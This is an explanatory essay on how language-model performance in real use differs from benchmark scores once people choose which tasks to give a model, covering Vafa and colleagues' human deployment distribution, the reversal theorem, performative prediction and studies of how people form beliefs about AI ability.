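# Evaluating language models on the tasks people choose to give them

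## What does a benchmark score leave out about a model in use?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to written requests; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers and companies compare models mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A task is one thing a person asks a model to do, including the wording of the request. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where it meant a groove that supported a levelling rod and gave surveyors a reference point for heights. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks will play a large part in deciding which general-purpose models count as carrying systemic risk.

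A good benchmark score does not guarantee good results in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between the two, and cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Part of the gap may come from users, who choose a model's tasks partly by what they believe it can do, so the tasks can change with the model.

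### The score as a weighted average

Write x for a task and f for a model, so that f(x) is the model's answer. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Each task has a weight p(x), and the weights add up to 1. The score is then

Σₓ p(x) · t(x, f(x)),

the sum over all tasks of weight times success. This is the form in which Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out standard evaluation. It is a fixed-distribution score: every model faces the same mix of tasks. If a test has 1,000 questions that count equally, each p(x) is 0.001 and the score is just the share of right answers.

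For a long time, people had little reason to argue about the weights in a benchmark score. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) trace benchmarking back to the buying of computers. In 1962 the Auerbach Corporation began to report how rival machines handled specific prototype tasks, and by 1976 the US government was running standard test programs when it bought computers. Buyers tested machines on the work they needed done, such as file management. From the 1980s IBM and DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted shared tests for speech recognition and machine translation, with public data and a referee to score the entries. Each of these systems did one job. People use a sentiment classifier for the same task it is tested on, sorting reviews into positive and negative, so a decent sample of reviews supplies roughly the right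 weights.

A general-purpose model has no natural sample of tasks to test it on. One person uses it to write code and another to summarise a doctor's notes. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants help with client emails. It is unclear which existing benchmark the owner should consult, and nobody can build a new one for every possible use.

Benchmark makers have to choose how much each task counts towards an average score. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a set of language-understanding tasks, weights them equally because it lacked "a fair criterion" for doing otherwise. This choice can affect how models rank overall. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) compared 55 models on the eight SuperGLUE tasks and found different winners in six of them. Rankings on single tasks agreed only moderately with the overall ranking, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.648, where 1 means an identical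 order.

Makers of composite scores now choose their weights more deliberately. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%, with a warning that the index may not apply directly to every use case. The organisation's *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law and finance, which weight each capability by how often it comes up in that field's real work. This is clearly better for a lawyer or an accountant, but each index still applies the same weights to every model.

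The weight given to each kind of task can change which model scores higher. In an invented example, model A gets 90% of coding tasks and 50% of letters right, while model B gets 70% of coding tasks and 80% of letters right. With equal weights, B leads by 75% to 70%. If four in five tasks are coding, A leads by 82% to 72%.

*New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain, and two models can differ significantly on the test questions without differing significantly on the wider population. But that population still consists of questions like those in the test, so generalized accuracy doesn't account for what people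 would choose to ask.

### Three ways a score can fail to carry over

The unsafe medical answers in the safety report could have different causes, each needing a different remedy. The exam questions may not measure clinical skill. Or they may measure it, but patients bring a different mix of problems from the one in the exam. Or people may choose which problems to bring to a model based on what they believe about it, so that another model would have received different problems.

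A test's construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which its scores are evidence about the ability they stand for. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. One example is AIME, a mathematics exam that bars calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it is poor evidence about problems with larger numbers. The review's exact percentages are uncertain because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper was only moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect).

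*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the mistake. If a model can go wrong in ways no person would, the same few questions prove much less about what it understands. This problem hardly came up with older systems, because people who see a program classify X-rays well credit it with that task and don't conclude that it understands vision.

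Mancoridis and colleagues tested this worry on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, though, a model still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and it misjudged ready-made examples a little over a quarter of the time (reported in the paper as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is guessing). All seven models are old by now, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates, because it concerns what anyone can infer from a passing mark.

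Even a valid test can give some kinds of cases the wrong weight for how a model is used. A difference between the mix of cases in the data and the mix in use is called distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which it arises naturally. A program for detecting tumours in tissue slides was right 93.2% of the time on new slides from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but 70.3% of the time on slides from a different hospital. A classifier of product reviews had an average accuracy of 71.9%, but only 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. These drops don't show what is typical, because Koh and colleagues deliberately picked datasets with large drops and left out others where the shift did little harm. The hospital comparison also doesn't rule out that the new hospital's slides were simply harder.

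In ordinary distribution shift, the right mix may be unknown, but it is the same for every model. Koh and colleagues treat the data as a mix of domains, such as hospitals or regions, and a shift as a change in each domain's share. An evaluator who has results for each domain and learns the true shares can reweight the results and compare the models fairly. In the invented case, anyone who learns that four tasks in five are coding can recalculate the scores and find that A wins.

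That repair stops working when the mix of tasks depends on the model, because a single p(x) can no longer describe the work of every model. Suppose coding makes up 80% of the tasks people bring to A, which is known for code, and only 30% of those they bring to B. A then succeeds 82% of the time and B 77%. If people instead misjudge A and bring it letters 80% of the time, its success rate falls to 58%, even though the model hasn't changed.

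Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x|f), the human deployment distribution, which is the mix of tasks people actually give to model f. Human-deployed performance is average success over that mix:

Σₓ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)).

A model affects its performance in use both through its answers and through which tasks people bring to it, so it can do worse in use than a rival it matches or beats on every task. Vafa and colleagues class this as a distribution shift that depends on how people perceive the model. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) puts the point bluntly for statisticians: "A benchmark score is not a deployment estimand". An estimand is the quantity someone sets out to estimate, and once users adapt to a system, the system is part of what generates the data.

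Earlier work on predictions that alter what they predict uses similar mathematics. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and they judge the model by its average loss on D(θ) instead of on one fixed distribution. The human deployment distribution has the same structure, except that the model changes people's requests instead of loan outcomes. Their framework also assumes that the same model gives rise to the same data whenever it is deployed, which fits language models badly. People learn about a model as they use it, so h(x|f) in the week of a release may not resemble h(x|f) a year later.

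### The choices a person makes

The business owner with the emails makes several decisions before a model does her any good or harm. She first decides whether to use the model. If she doesn't, her tasks never enter h(x|f), and a record of the model's use doesn't show how it would have done on them. If she does, she decides which tasks to give it, perhaps the meeting notes but not the client emails. Then she decides how to ask. A one-line request and a page of instructions are different tasks in the formula, even if she wants the same thing from both, because the model receives different words. Once she has the answer, she decides whether to accept it, correct it or throw it away.

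Everything that happens before she sends the request shapes h(x|f), but what she does with the answer isn't measured, because t scores only what the model wrote. A mistake counts as 0 whether she catches it and loses a few minutes or sends it on and possibly loses a client. Human-deployed performance is closer to use than a benchmark score is, but it still doesn't measure the outcome she cares about. Her decisions also affect one another, since a bad answer today changes what she will give the model tomorrow.

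### Where the idea came from

Lubars and Tan (2019) had already studied which tasks people want to give to machines in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*. They drew up 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to reading bedtime stories, and collected about 1,000 responses on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each respondent considered one task and chose among four degrees of delegation: no AI, a person in the lead with AI help, AI in the lead with a person's help, or full automation. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any of the tasks. Of the factors measured, trust in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. This is only weak evidence that beliefs influence choices, because no more than five people judged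 each task in each version of the survey, and they stated a preference about an imaginary system without having to act on it.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, criticized leaderboards, which rank models publicly by benchmark score. They drew on the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good. Users benefit from a model's low cost, speed and robustness as well as its accuracy, but most leaderboards rank by accuracy alone, so the top model can be worthless to someone who cannot afford to run it. They proposed letting users set their own weights on these qualities, which would in effect give each user a personal leaderboard. They also suggested inferring what people value from the models they use, though usage statistics are seldom public and people may choose a model without complete information.

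Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had let users differ in what they want from a model. Four years later, Vafa and colleagues addressed incomplete information by looking at what users believe about the model, citing Lubars and Tan for the link between belief and delegation. In their proposed mechanism behind h(x|f), people try a model on a few questions, judge from the answers how it would do on others, and hand over the tasks they expect it to get right.

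## How can a better model do worse once people choose its tasks?

To separate the effect of a model's answers from the effect of the tasks people bring it, Vafa and colleagues compare a pair of models in which one clearly gives better answers. Model f₁ dominates model f₂ if f₁ gets right every task that f₂ gets right, so that

t(x, f₁(x)) ≥ t(x, f₂(x)) for every task x.

Dominance requires more than a higher average. A model that gets 90% of a test right doesn't dominate one that gets 40% right if the stronger model misses even one question that the weaker one gets right.

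### The theorem

On a fixed mix of tasks, a dominating model never scores lower. To see why, multiply both sides of the inequality by the weight p(x), which is never negative, and add up over all tasks:

Σₓ p(x) · t(x, f₁(x)) ≥ Σₓ p(x) · t(x, f₂(x)).

This holds for any set of weights, so people who disagree about how much coding should count in a benchmark would still agree that f₁ does at least as well as f₂.

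The order can flip when each model has its own mix. Vafa and colleagues prove this for any two "non-trivial" models, meaning that f₁ gets at least one task wrong and f₂ gets at least one right. Call the first task z and the second z′. They must be different tasks, because f₁ also gets z′ right. Now suppose people bring f₁ nothing but z, and f₂ nothing but z′. In symbols, h(z|f₁) = 1 and h(z′|f₂) = 1, with no weight on anything else. Human-deployed performance is then

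- for f₁: t(z, f₁(z)) = 0
- for f₂: t(z′, f₂(z′)) = 1.

The better model scores 0% and the worse one 100%. The proof requires that the better model is sometimes wrong and the worse one is sometimes right, since a model that never errs scores 100% on any tasks people choose, and a model that is never right scores 0%.

The arithmetic is the same as in Simpson's paradox, in which an advantage that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the total. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, treated men recover more often than untreated men (61% against 57%), and treated women more often than untreated women (44% against 40%), yet the overall recovery rate is 50% with or without treatment. The overall rates are equal because the treated group has a larger share of women, who recover less often in this example. Giving both groups the same share of women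 would restore the treatment's advantage, just as a fixed p(x) restores the better model's advantage.

### An example from mathematics

Vafa and colleagues use two models to illustrate how a better one can do worse. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The narrow model can do nothing else, while the broad model can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user correctly infers that the narrow model is good only for arithmetic and uses it only for that. But the user wrongly infers that the broad model can do all mathematics and gives it every kind of question, including the single-variable calculus it fails at.

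Their example has no numbers, so suppose there are 100 questions on arithmetic, 50 on single-variable calculus, and 50 on multivariable calculus. Suppose a right answer earns the user 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a question the user doesn't give the model counts as 0.

| | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on all 200 questions | 50% | 75% |
| Questions the user hands over | 100 | 200 |
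| Right answers on those questions | 100% | 75% |
| Points for the user | 100 | 0 |

The broad model dominates the narrow one and leads by 25 percentage points on the full set, but it trails by 25 percentage points in use. The user also ends up with a net score of zero, because 50 mistakes at 3 points each cancel the 150 points from right answers.

The last row depends heavily on the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the user scores 100 with either model. If it loses half a point, the user scores 125 with the broad model, which is then the better choice even though the user still trusts it with a kind of question it always gets wrong. In all three cases, average success on the chosen tasks is 75% for the broad model and 100% for the other, so the user can't rely on it to choose between them.

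### How large a shift does a reversal need?

The proof lets people's choices depend on the model in any way, including unlikely ones, such as adopting a model only to ask it one question that it gets wrong. It also allows choices under which the better model stays ahead. The theorem therefore shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often one happens.

The framework of performative prediction offers a way to narrow this down. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the loss of a newly deployed model into two parts. One is its loss on the data that the current model brings about. The other is the change in its loss when the data shift in response to the new model. The same split works for human-deployed performance. Writing t₁ and t₂ for the two models' success on task x, the lead of f₁ over f₂ in use is

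Σₓ h(x|f₂) · (t₁ − t₂) + Σₓ (h(x|f₁) − h(x|f₂)) · t₁.

The first sum compares the models on the tasks people already bring to f₂. If f₁ dominates, this sum is never negative, so any reversal has to come from the second sum, which measures how f₁'s performance changes when people change its tasks.

If δ is the share of the mix that changes between the two models, the second sum can't be lower than −δ. It equals −δ only if f₁ gets right everything people stop bringing and wrong everything they bring instead. So a dominating model can fall behind in use only if δ is larger than its lead on the old mix. If it leads by 8 points there, more than 8% of the tasks must change for it to fall behind. In the mathematics example, the lead on arithmetic is zero and half the mix changes from arithmetic to calculus. The broad model gets half of the calculus right, so its success falls by 25 points out of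 a possible 50.

Nothing in the theorem limits δ. Perdomo and colleagues do limit it in their framework, because otherwise they could not guarantee that repeated retraining converges. They assume that a small change in a model's parameters (the numbers set during training) causes only a small change in the data. This assumption seems risky for language models, because a new name or an advertising campaign can change the tasks people bring to a model without changing any parameter. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), which applies the framework to language models, argues that their users have more room to adapt than users of recommender systems had.

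The same framework shows why a firm can't safely pick its next model by testing candidates on the requests its current model receives. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that results from deploying it, but a stable model isn't necessarily the best one to deploy. In the mathematics example, the narrow model would receive only arithmetic requests, which both models always get right. Testing on those requests would give no reason to switch, even for a user who would know exactly which calculus questions to give the broad model.

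Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also point out that a predictor can achieve a low loss by doing well on the data as they stand, which they call learning, or by pushing the data towards cases that are easier to predict, which they call steering. Steering would be an unattractive way to improve a language model's human-deployed performance. A company could raise the figure by discouraging people from making any difficult requests, because h(x|f) always sums to 1 and so doesn't reflect how many tasks people hand over. A model that people trust with only ten easy questions a year can therefore score 100%.

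Researchers on selective classification, who study programs that may decline to classify a case, have dealt with a similar problem for years. Their usual error measure, selective risk, is the average error on the cases a program accepts. Because this measure considers only accepted predictions, as *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) notes, researchers look at accuracy together with coverage, the share of cases accepted. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes the standard evaluation, a curve of accuracy against coverage, and newer measures that multiply the two. An evaluation of language models in use also needs something like coverage, or it will favor models that people hardly use.

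### Value when beliefs are accurate

Points solve the coverage problem, because a task the person keeps simply adds nothing. They also show when a person should hand a task over. Let a right answer be worth g and let a wrong one cost l. If the chance of success is q, handing over the task is worth g·q − l·(1 − q) on average. This is positive when

q > l / (g + l).

The right-hand side is the deployment threshold. The person hands over a task when they believe the chance of success is above it. In the mathematics example, the threshold is 3/4. Vafa and colleagues use the same rule with the gain set to 1 and the loss to α, which gives a threshold of α/(1 + α). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the rule to a model that may answer "I don't know". If tests penalised wrong answers by t/(1 − t) points, a model would gain from answering only when its confidence was above t. A penalty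 of 9 points corresponds to a threshold of 90%.

Vafa and colleagues stop at average success in their theorem. Carrying the argument on to value gives a more reassuring result for some users. People can't judge every task separately, so suppose a user sorts tasks into groups, such as meeting notes and client emails. Group k makes up a share wₖ of all the user's tasks, and model f succeeds on a fraction qₖ(f) of it. Suppose the user's beliefs are calibrated, which here means that the believed success rate for each group is the actual one. The user then hands over exactly the groups that are worth handing over, and the average value per task is

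V(f) = Σₖ wₖ · max(0, g·qₖ(f) − l·(1 − qₖ(f))).

If f₁ dominates f₂, its success rate is at least as high in every group. No term in the sum gets smaller when a success rate rises, so V(f₁) is at least V(f₂). A user with calibrated beliefs about the same groups therefore never loses value by switching to a dominating model. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models calibrated users who choose in the same way, and finds that they gain from a model even where users who can't tell which tasks it does well should refuse it.

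Average success can still fall. The business owner again has 50 meeting notes and 50 client emails. A good result earns her 2 points and a bad one loses her 3, so her threshold is 0.6. The old model gets all the notes and half of the emails right, so she gives it only the notes and earns 100 points, or 1.0 per task across all 100 tasks. The new model gets all the notes and 70% of the emails right, so she gives it both. It gets 85 tasks right and 15 wrong, so average success on the tasks she chose drops from 1.0 to 0.85. Her points rise to 170 − 45 = 125, or 1.25 per task.

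Anyone tracking the model's success rate in her office would report a decline, even though she has found a second use for it. This will happen whenever a model becomes good enough to use for a new kind of work but is still worse at it than at the old kind, which is presumably common when models improve. A fall in performance on the tasks people choose is therefore weak evidence of harm unless someone also knows which tasks people have started or stopped giving the model.

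### Where value can still fall

If the owner sorts her tasks as before, she can lose value from a dominating model only if her beliefs are wrong in a way that changes her decision. If she thinks the new model gets 95% of emails right when it gets 70%, she hands them over, which she should do anyway, so the mistake does no harm.

Suppose instead that the new model gets 28 of the 50 emails right, compared with 25 for the old one. After seeing a few good replies, she decides that it has mastered email and gives it all 50. Its success rate of 56% is just below her threshold, so the emails lose her 10 points (56 gained and 66 lost) and her total falls from 100 to 90. The opposite mistake can lose her far more points. If an odd reply early on leads her to distrust the new model with everything except ten short notes, she earns only 20 points, while the model's average success on the tasks she gives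 it stays at 100%. Both mistakes are plausible because people form these beliefs from a handful of answers.

A user can also start to group tasks more coarsely. In the mathematics example with a penalty of 2, the threshold is two thirds, and a user who gives the narrow model only arithmetic earns 100 points. Suppose that, after seeing the broad model do well on hard calculus, the user starts to think of mathematics as a single subject. The user knows that the broad model gets 75% of mathematics right, so it is sensible to hand over all 200 questions, but doing so earns only 150 − 100 = 50 points. The 75% figure is accurate for mathematics as a whole but much too high for single-variable calculus. If the user had kept arithmetic and calculus separate, with success rates of 100% and 50%, they would have handed over only the arithmetic and still earned 100 points.

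A model whose failures are easy to describe can be more useful to a person than a stronger one whose failures are scattered. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues this for AI systems that advise someone who can either accept the advice or solve the problem alone. Its experiments on real datasets from high-stakes fields showed that the most accurate system did not always give the best expected result for the person and system together, and that predictable behaviour may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

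The guarantee also assumes that the person who decides is the one who gains or loses. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and chooses how much effort to spend checking the AI's output. Access to AI never makes a rational worker worse off, because the worker can ignore it, but that option doesn't protect the worker's employer.

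Under their default numbers, a better AI can leave the institution worse off. The worker gets the task right 75% of the time by hand. A success is worth 14 points more than a failure to the worker and 26 points more to the institution, and each point of effort the worker spends counts as only 0.3 points against the institution. Suppose the worker can't spot the AI's errors and spends 1.8 points of effort doing the task by hand. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, delegating would save the worker 1.8 points but lower the expected value of the outcome by 2.1 points (0.15 × 14), so the worker does the task. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, that loss shrinks to 1.4 points and the worker delegates. The institution then loses 2.6 points of expected value (0.10 × 26) and saves 0.54 points in effort, so it is about 2 points worse off with the better AI, even though everyone's beliefs are correct.

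Huang and colleagues offer little evidence that this happens in practice, and don't claim to. They fit the model to one clinician from a dataset of diagnoses, who matched the experts on 17 of 38 cases (44.7%) alone and 15 (39.5%) with an AI's help, while taking about a third less time. The clinician may have traded accuracy for time, but a difference of two cases could also be due to chance.

Perhaps the most important limit is that real models rarely dominate their predecessors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for "negative flips", tasks that an old version gets right and its replacement gets wrong. They compared old and new versions of five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each old version had between 43 and 125 correct answers that qualified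 for the comparison, and its replacement got 10 to 17 of those problems wrong. The models were small and each gave only one answer per problem, but a single negative flip is enough to rule out dominance.

The theorem still holds here, because a reversal should be hardest to produce under dominance, but the reassuring result about value does not. Suppose the updated model gets 42 of the owner's emails right, up from 25, and 35 of her notes, down from 50. Its total rises from 75 to 77 of her 100 tasks. Both groups are now above her threshold, so she gives it both. She earns 85 points, down from 100, even though she knows both success rates exactly. With the old model, she could avoid mistakes entirely by delegating only the notes, but the new model makes some in both groups.

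Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested such updates on people. They call an update "globally compatible" if the new system gets right everything that the old one did, the same condition as dominance. Workers hired on Mechanical Turk played a game in which an AI named Marvin judged whether objects were defective. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's judgement, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or use a perfect method that earned nothing. The threshold for accepting was therefore 80%, which was also Marvin's accuracy at the start, so a player who always accepted would break even on average. To earn money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

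Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy went up to 85%. For some players the update was compatible, meaning that it added no new errors. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. These players did better than they would have without an update. For other players, Marvin began making errors in new places. They had to learn its weak spots again, and did worse than players whose Marvin never improved. Their results levelled off after the disruption.

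The game is simpler than ordinary use of a language model. Players saw Marvin's judgement on every object before deciding, its errors followed a simple, visible rule, and they learned the result each time. But the experiment shows that people can earn less with a more accurate system when their beliefs no longer match it. Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary retraining preserves a classifier's correct answers. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. On that task, with one common method, the second classifier was clearly more accurate overall but correctly classified only 40% of the cases that the first had got right.

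## How do people judge what a model can do?

In the Marvin game, players could learn where the AI failed because it judged only one kind of object and its errors followed a simple rule. The business owner has less evidence, since she may have to guess whether a model can answer a client after watching it summarise two sets of meeting notes. Vafa and colleagues call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function.

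Write b(x|f) for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will get task x right. Once the person has seen how f answered another question, x′, the belief becomes b(x|x′, f). This updated belief is the output of the human generalization function, and the change in belief is

b(x|x′, f) − b(x|f).

A change in a person's belief affects which tasks she gives the model only if the belief crosses her deployment threshold. If the owner's threshold is 0.6, a good summary that raises her belief about emails from 0.3 to 0.5 doesn't change what she does.

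### The survey

Vafa and colleagues measured the function with a survey on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Each respondent read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right, then saw how a model had done on another question and could revise the estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: 57 from MMLU, which tests academic and professional subjects, and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles meant to be hard for models. The survey didn't name any model.

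In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most estimates didn't change, since a right answer about a TV sitcom gives little reason to reconsider a model's arithmetic. To avoid using most of the survey on such pairs, Vafa and colleagues collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. The resulting collection of 18,972 examples is a good record of which inferences people make, but it greatly overstates how often one answer changes their minds about another task.

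They then tested how well various programs could predict whether a belief would change. For the test, they showed each of 492 pairs to at least eight people and took the majority response. Beliefs changed for 43% of the pairs. They scored the programs by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a random pair that changed beliefs than to a random pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

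| What the prediction used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Only whether the first answer was right | 0.60 |
| That, plus whether both questions came from the same task | 0.69 |
| GPT-4, after ten examples | 0.64 |
| Llama-2 13B, trained on the survey data | 0.79 |
| BERT, trained on the survey data | 0.81 |

The results suggest that people generalize in fairly regular ways, and that the wording of the two questions accounts for much of the pattern. Vafa and colleagues also suggest that larger language models may have lost some of the information needed to predict people's generalizations, but their comparison of models is poor evidence for this. BERT was trained on 18,480 survey responses while GPT-4 was given only ten, and the larger of two Llama-2 models outperformed the smaller one (0.79 against 0.76) when both were trained on the full data.

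BERT's score is also somewhat inflated. Vafa and colleagues drew two thirds of the test pairs from the top 1% of the sampler's predictions and one third from the bottom 1%, so the test left out the pairs in the middle, which are the hardest to predict. Even so, people can have changed their beliefs on at most about 65% of the pairs from the top 1%, since they did so on only 43% of all test pairs. The test also covered only whether a belief would change, but an evaluator who wants to know h(x|f) needs to know by how much.

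Vafa and colleagues next ran BERT on 10,000 random pairs of questions, once as if the model being judged had answered the first question correctly and once as if it had answered incorrectly. The average predicted chance that a person would change their belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT was trained on a sample with a high proportion of changes. The survey responses show the same asymmetry, however. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour is unlikely to change anyone's mind about whether the model can answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to. One respondent explained a change of belief by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

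### Easy mistakes and hard successes

That respondent was reasoning as a teacher might about a pupil. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes this kind of reasoning with a model borrowed from school testing. In the model, a person thinks of an AI as having one level of ability within a subject and of each problem as having a difficulty. Success becomes more likely as ability rises and less likely as difficulty rises. The model also assumes that success on a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

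Suppose an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong one gets 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard problems right, while a weak one gets 80% and 20%. By Bayes' rule, a right answer to an easy problem raises the chance that the AI is strong from 50% to only 54%, while a right answer to a hard one raises it to 75%. A wrong answer to a hard problem lowers the chance to 33%, and a wrong answer to an easy one lowers it to 20%.

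There is nothing wrong with this reasoning as long as "easy" means easy for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux's hypothesis is that people use human difficulty instead, at least in part. They write the difficulty a person perceives as

λ · (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) · (difficulty for the AI),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. The researchers then paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's success on particular problems, with a bonus for accuracy, and another 222 to predict the success of a randomly chosen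 person.

Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest ones right, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, predictions fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.65 points for a person. Among the most optimistic tenth of those who predicted a person's success, they fell by 0.35 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. The gap may therefore largely reflect a belief that machines are better at mathematics, rather than a tendency to project only half as much difficulty onto an AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a study with 24 everyday tasks in easy and difficult versions, likewise found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks.

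Participants also revised their beliefs in the predicted way. Each saw one result and then reconsidered an earlier prediction about a different, hard problem. According to the estimates, a success on a problem that 87% of people get wrong raised belief in ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success on one that only 7% get wrong. The effect was smaller after failures, with a failure on an easy problem lowering belief by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

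In Vafa and colleagues' survey, before seeing any results, participants put ChatGPT's chance of success at exactly 100% in 43% of their predictions. A right answer can't raise a belief that is already at 100%, which may be another reason why beliefs changed more often after wrong answers.

ChatGPT has improved a lot since 2023. A current model would presumably get nearly all of these school problems right, and people who still expected it to fail on the hard ones would be too pessimistic. Projection would still mislead them in any field where the model's mistakes don't match what people find difficult.

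### One ability or several?

If people think a model has a single ability, what they learn about it in one subject should affect their beliefs about every other. The survey suggests they don't go that far, since most random pairs didn't change people's beliefs. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people see ability in mathematics as closely related to ability in physics but not in literature. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested how much people treat abilities in different subjects as separate, and whether they do so less for an AI than for a person.

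Kelly and colleagues had 203 workers on Mechanical Turk answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an "AI system". Two thirds of the workers then saw the actual scores. The researchers matched the AI's accuracy to that of the human partners in each topic, so that a difference between the estimates for AI and human partners would reflect people's beliefs about AI, not its performance.

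Workers who never saw the scores estimated, on average, that the AI's score was 3.0 questions out of 12 higher than their own, and that another person's was only 0.8 higher. Workers who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets of questions and slowly after that. On the last set, they still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

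To find out how workers judged their partner's abilities, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, the same family of models that Dreyfuss and Raux drew on. It explains a score by a − d, where a is the ability a worker attributes to the partner and d is how hard the worker thinks the set is for that partner. A version with a separate ability for each topic predicted workers' later estimates better than a version with one overall ability, so workers did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected the AI's abilities to be much more correlated across topics than a person's, even after seeing scores. The actual correlations were similar for both kinds of partner.

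This is good evidence that people find it hard to give up the idea of a general machine intelligence, but weaker evidence that the idea is wrong. For each topic, Kelly and colleagues chose a program with the right accuracy to act as the AI partner, so the workers were not really judging one system. If they judged a single real model, their expectation that its abilities are related might be more accurate.

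A model can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. Mancoridis and colleagues, for example, found that models misapplied concepts they had defined correctly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers who use language models to simulate people in experiments about this problem.

### Predicting what a model will choose

Many requests have no right answer. If the owner asks a model to offer a refund to an unhappy client, she needs to predict how generous it will be, and her own idea of a fair refund may affect her guess. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 study of such predictions with 300 people in the United States. Participants first made nine economic choices for themselves, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or to bet on a gamble. They then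 predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a human user, and earned a bonus for coming within 10% of it. The chatbot was GPT-4o, although participants didn't know that.

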